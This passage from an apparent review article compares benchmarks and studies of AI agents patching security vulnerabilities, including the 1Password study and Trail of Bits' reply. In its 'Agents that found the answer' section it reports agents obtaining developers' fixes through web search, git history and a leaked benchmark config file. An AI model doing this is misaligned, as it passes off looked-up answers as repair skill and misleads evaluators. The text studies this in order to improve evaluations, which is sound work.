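The developers replaced the sum with a direct check for an argument that isn't a string. With their fix, `range(9.9, '0')` treats `'0'` as a number and counts down from 9.9 to 0.9. Another possible patch checks both types just before the string access and raises an error if either is wrong. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests, but the patch that raises an error fails the maintainers' test, which compares the result of `range(9.9, '0')` with the expected list.

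For the image parser, a maintainers' test might load a 300 × 219 image and check that the parser counts 65,700 pixels. The guard on line 5 and the patch that rejects every image with more than 65,535 pixels would both fail this test. The maintainers know whether the format allows large images, so their test would settle whether the parser should accept them.

The maintainers' test doesn't exist until somebody has fixed the bug, so an agent can't use it to validate a patch for a new crash. It also covers only the inputs the developers thought of. Le and colleagues treat the share of patches that pass as a lower bound on the share of good ones, since a sound repair may return a different error code from the one the test expects. But they also accept that some tests may be too narrow and let bad patches through, so the true share could also be lower than the pass rate.

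Meta (2025) avoided the need for such tests in AutoPatchBench, its benchmark of C and C++ fuzzing crashes from ARVO. The benchmark fuzzes the patched program, then uses white-box differential testing to compare its internal state with that of the developers' fixed version. On an image of 300 × 219 pixels, the parser with the guard stores 164 in `img->size`, while the parser with the wider type stores 65,700. The comparison would expose the guard even if nothing crashed and no developer had thought to test large images.

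State comparison can also cover many more inputs than one hand-written test, but it can reject a good repair that differs from the reference patch, as PatchBench's comparison of outputs can. Some of the fall from about 61% to 5% in Meta's trial with Gemini 1.5 Pro could therefore be due to sound patches being rejected.

### How many patches passed

Le and colleagues gave the same agent, OpenCode, three Claude models in turn. The prompt included a description of the bug and the build and test commands, but not the PoC input:

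| Model | Crash stopped | Existing tests passed | Maintainers' test passed | Crash stopped, but maintainers' test failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 |

Almost every patch passed the existing tests, so those tests hardly help tell good patches from bad ones. With Opus 4.7, the newest of the three models, about a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed the maintainers' test.

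Le and colleagues conclude that newer models improve much faster at suppressing crashes than at satisfying maintainers, but their table supports this only for the step from Sonnet 4.0 to Sonnet 4.5. From Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, the strongest model, the share of crashes stopped rose by 12.5 percentage points and the share of maintainers' tests passed rose by 16.9. The gap between the two therefore narrowed, though it is still wide. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

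These results also say little about memory-safety bugs in particular. Go accounts for 62 of the 112 bugs, and C and C++ for only 25. The Go examples include a decoder that reads an unlimited amount of input and an HTML filter that lets dangerous code through. The study's breakdown by language covers only Sonnet 4.0:

| Language | Bugs | Build and test commands in the prompt | Crash stopped | Existing tests passed | Maintainers' test passed |
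|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ | 25 | Yes | 92.0% | 88.0% | 36.0% |
| C and C++ | 25 | No | 72.0% | 92.0% | 28.0% |
| Go | 62 | Yes | 69.4% | 100% | 41.9% |
| Go | 62 | No | 72.6% | 100% | 40.3% |
| Rust | 25 | Yes | 84.0% | 100% | 56.0% |
| Rust | 25 | No | 80.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |

With the commands, the agent stopped more of the crashes in C and C++ than in the other languages, but it passed fewer of the maintainers' tests. It stopped 23 of the 25 crashes and passed 9 of the tests. A replay may therefore overstate success most in the languages where researchers rely on it most, although 25 bugs from ten projects are too few to be sure.

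Giving agents the build and test commands let them stop five more C and C++ crashes, a gain of 20 percentage points. The commands made much less difference in Go and Rust, where nearly every project builds with the language's standard command. A C project may use CMake, a hand-written `Makefile` or its own script, and an agent that can't build the program can't test its patch. Two studies of the same model and the same bugs can therefore report 72% and 92%, depending on whether they give the agent the commands. With the commands, only two more patches passed the maintainers' tests.

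Le and colleagues also tested how much the PoC input helps. In Go, the input is a short program that calls the faulty function, and adding it to the prompt raised the share of bugs stopped from 69.4% to 95.2% and the share of maintainers' tests passed from 41.9% to 48.4%. In C and C++, it is usually a file of raw bytes, and telling the agent where to find the file changed neither figure.

Le and colleagues explain that raw bytes are hard to interpret and that the agent already had ASan's stack trace. The share of crashes stopped was also already 92%, so it had little room to rise. But the pass rate on the maintainers' tests could have risen much further, and on the image parser the bytes of the PoC input gave the best evidence for the root cause. At least with Sonnet 4.0, giving the agent the file wasn't enough for it to use the file well.

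### Agents that found the answer

For the main experiments, Le and colleagues cut the agent off from the internet, deleted the project's history and hid the files used for grading. They had seen what happens without these precautions, and they describe three cases with Claude Code and Sonnet 4.5:

- **Web search.** The bug was in a Go package for the compression format xz. After reading the description, the agent made four web requests in a row, and the last one fetched the developers' fix. It then wrote a matching patch, which passed every check.
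- **Git history.** The bug was in bluemonday, a Go package that removes dangerous HTML. The description mentioned an earlier issue, number 56. The agent searched the history for that number and found an older commit with the same kind of change, which it followed almost line for line.
- **A configuration file.** The bug was a null dereference in PHP's debugger, written in C. The agent could read a folder that contained a configuration file for the benchmark. The file gave the path to the developers' patch, and the agent's edits were identical to it.

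None of these agents broke a rule. A developer who learned that a bug was related to issue 56 would also look up how the project had fixed that issue. The flaw is in the benchmark if it counts finding an existing fix as skill at repair.

Le and colleagues checked 13 benchmarks and datasets for such leaks. SEC-bench and ARVO both keep the full Git history, and SEC-bench's containers allow outgoing connections. An agent could therefore look up a fix unless whoever runs the benchmark removes the history and blocks the network. Looked-up fixes could also explain very high scores on SEC-bench, as could the memorised fixes that Shen and colleagues suspected.

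PatchAgent came out best in the survey, although it deletes the Git history only from the copy of the code that it patches, not from the copy that the model reads. The risk is probably small, because Git stores old code in compressed form and the model can only view lines of text. (Xing also worked on PatchAgent, so this isn't a fully independent verdict.)

### Correct fixes marked wrong

Mistakes in a benchmark can also lower an agent's score. In the Go web framework Fiber, an agent fixed the root cause of a bug and then extended an existing test to cover it. The maintainers had changed the same test in their fix. When the grading program tried to apply their test changes, the lines no longer matched and Git rejected the whole change, so the program recorded the agent's correct patch as a failure. In one full run, such collisions affected about 32% of the bugs. Le and colleagues now restore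 the original test files before adding the maintainers' changes.

Claude Code also ran slowly because the researchers' server didn't forward requests to the smaller model that checks each shell command for safety before it runs. Claude Code waited about two minutes for each check, then ran the command anyway, so 15 commands would use up the study's usual limit of 30 minutes. The agent's own log didn't show the delay. In a benchmark, it would look as if the model had failed to repair large projects, where an agent has to run the most commands.

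Wang and colleagues describe replays, existing tests and fuzzing as "complete but not sound", meaning that every good patch passes these checks but some bad ones do too. The Fiber case shows that good patches aren't guaranteed to pass once the grading program also has to add new tests to files that the agent may have changed.

### 1Password's six vulnerabilities

The most widely reported estimate of how often agents' patches are right comes from 1Password, which makes a password manager. In August 2026, its new research team published *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet. They chose six serious vulnerabilities disclosed between 26 March and 12 May 2026, recent enough that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. They deliberately picked hard cases, in which the official fix had to change several files, functions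 or code paths.

Only one of the six is clearly a memory-safety bug:

| Vulnerability | Software | Description | Memory-safety bug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-8512 | Chrome | Use-after-free in the code that gives websites access to files | Yes |
| CVE-2026-45185 | Exim, a mail server | Attacker can run code without logging in | Likely, but not stated |
| CVE-2026-31431 ("Copy Fail") | Linux kernel | Ordinary user can gain full control | Not stated |
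| CVE-2026-34197 | ActiveMQ, a messaging server | Attacker with a login can run code | No |
| CVE-2026-22738 | Spring AI, a Java library | Attacker can run code without logging in | No |
| GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g | Gemini CLI, a coding agent | Attacker can run code through text that the agent reads | No |

Exim and the kernel are written in C, but 1Password describes those two bugs only by what an attacker gains. The Exim bug is a likely memory-safety bug, because remote code execution in a C program often begins with corrupted memory. The last three programs are written in Java or TypeScript, which manage memory automatically. The study's overall figures therefore don't measure how often agents repair memory-safety bugs.

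Mierczuk and colleagues used Codex with ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. They ran each agent in three ways: with a single attempt, with repeated attempts guided by a validation program, and with freedom to explore. They combined each of these ways with nine prompts per vulnerability, some containing wrong information, and repeated each combination 20 times. That makes 540 patches for each model and vulnerability, or 6,480 in total. They left out 400 runs in which the agent seemed to have looked for the official fix.

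1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the remaining 6,080 patches:

- 26.0% closed the vulnerability without harming anything else.
- 20.1% closed it but changed unrelated behaviour, for example by rejecting valid input.
- 53.9% left it open, added a new vulnerability, or both.

Some of the successful patches would also count as symptom fixes by the definition used for the memory-safety studies. More than a third of the patches in the first two groups were fragile, because they blocked access to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. In Spring AI, for example, user input could reach a component that evaluates expressions and can run code. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the input instead of replacing the component with a restricted one, which would be a proper fix.

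### How far the grades can be trusted

Most of these patches had no human grader. The model that wrote each patch graded it in a new conversation, the other model also graded it, and the study averaged the two grades. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, cites several of the paper's admissions about how well this grading worked, including that the automatic grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time.

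Copy Fail shows how a wrong reference patch can mislead a grader. The kernel developers' first fix contained an off-by-one error, which they corrected in the next commit. The graders had only the first fix as their reference. Of the agents' 783 patches for Copy Fail, 248 contained the same error, and the graders caught it in only 24. Counting the other 224 would raise the share of all patches in the study that add a new vulnerability from 4.5% to about 8.2%.

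The Chrome bug, the clearest memory-safety case, has a similar problem. Many patches used the same overall design as the official fix, but around 40% of these moved the use-after-free into a callback, a function the program runs later, instead of removing it. The graders counted many of these faulty patches as clean fixes.

Both errors made the agents look better than they were. They suggest that the 26.0% is too high, which would strengthen 1Password's argument, although flyingpenguin presents them as proof that 1Password's figures are false. The grades may also contain errors that made the agents look worse, since a match rate of 65.9% is low enough to allow many.

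The study also has no comparison with human programmers. The kernel developers' faulty first fix suggests that people don't always succeed on the first attempt either. flyingpenguin adds that the maintainers of the web server freenginx replaced a Trail of Bits patch with their own, which contained a crash that any client could trigger. Two cases can't provide a human success rate, but they make it hard to know whether 26% is bad for bugs this difficult.

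### Trail of Bits' reply

Trail of Bits answered on 15 September with a post called *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. Wheeler summarises its main objections in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation: some prompts told the agent to apply the wrong fix, others forbade it to test its patch, and the models ran at their default reasoning settings, not the highest available.

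Trail of Bits also counted how many patches blocked the exploit supplied with each vulnerability. It left out runs in which the agent appeared to have used the official fix, and found that 2,634 of 3,067 (86%) blocked the exploit.

That figure is compatible with the 26.0% because the two measure different things. Trail of Bits' 86% counts patches that stop one known exploit, while 1Password's 26.0% counts only patches that close every known route to the vulnerability, leave other behaviour alone and add no new weakness. The guard on line 5 of the image parser stops the PoC input, so Trail of Bits would count it as a success. 1Password would count it as a failure because the inversion flag still leads to an overflow. Wheeler notes that Trail of Bits itself calls 86% far too generous as a rate of full repairs.

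The two figures also cover different sets of patches (3,067 is about half of 6,080), so subtracting one from the other would not give the share of patches that only blocked the exploit. But PatchBench and the study by Le and colleagues also found that far more patches stopped the crash than repaired the bug.

The objection about misleading prompts is harder to assess. Wrong information clearly hurts: 1Password reports 15% clean fixes when the prompt gave a wrong cause or fix, and 31% when the information was carefully checked and correct. If these figures are right, removing the bad prompts would improve the result only slightly, and about two thirds of the patches would still have some fault.

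However, flyingpenguin quotes the August paper as giving a rate of 65.0% with correct guidance. At that rate, the wrong prompts would explain much of the poor result, and Trail of Bits' objection would be strong. 1Password's page refers to updates made on 26 October, which may explain the difference, or the two figures may cover different groups of prompts. The overall figure of 26.0% is the same in both versions.

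A prompt with wrong information can be fair, because real bug reports often get the cause wrong and a developer may pass that mistake on to an agent. ASan's report on the image parser, for example, points to `fill_row`. But some of the prompts in this study also prescribed a fix, which a sanitizer report doesn't do. Forbidding tests also removes the step in the repair loop that lets an agent notice a failed patch. An average over good and bad prompts depends on how many of each the researchers chose to include, and nobody knows how often developers write bad ones.

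The way people reported the study added to the dispute. Wheeler points out that news summaries often left out that the study covered only complex vulnerabilities. flyingpenguin complained that the title of 1Password's own post didn't mention this either, though the current title does.

### What each side has to gain

Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer. 1Password sells a product that controls which passwords and other credentials an AI agent can use, so evidence that agents need supervision suits its business. The study also introduced its new research team. But 1Password also uses AI for security work. *Scaling security reviews at 1Password* (Barker, 2026) describes the company's AI code reviewer. About two thirds of the reactions its security engineers left on the tool's findings were negative, and the company has since added a stage that investigates each finding.

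Trail of Bits works with OpenAI on Patch the Planet, and one of the two models in the study was OpenAI's. The paper also criticises two patches from that programme, so Trail of Bits was defending its own work. In *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), Trail of Bits says the programme is different because the company supplies patches as well as bug reports, and that over 30 projects have joined.

The people involved also know each other. In *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, Hussain (2026) says that all the 1Password researchers had most recently worked at Trail of Bits, and that she used to work there too. She criticises 1Password's paper for its arithmetic errors, its small number of academic references and its claim that very little earlier work exists. The paper doesn't cite AutoPatchBench, for example.

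In the response that 1Password published, Anthropic, whose model was the other one in the study, doesn't dispute the need for better checks. It says that producing patches has become faster than verifying them. It recommends running the patched program rather than only reading the code, and having experts make the final decision. 1Password has released its software and all 6,480 patches, including the 400 it excluded, so other researchers could run new exploits and behaviour tests on the same patches. Those tests would be more reliable than the models' grades or a replay of the supplied exploit.
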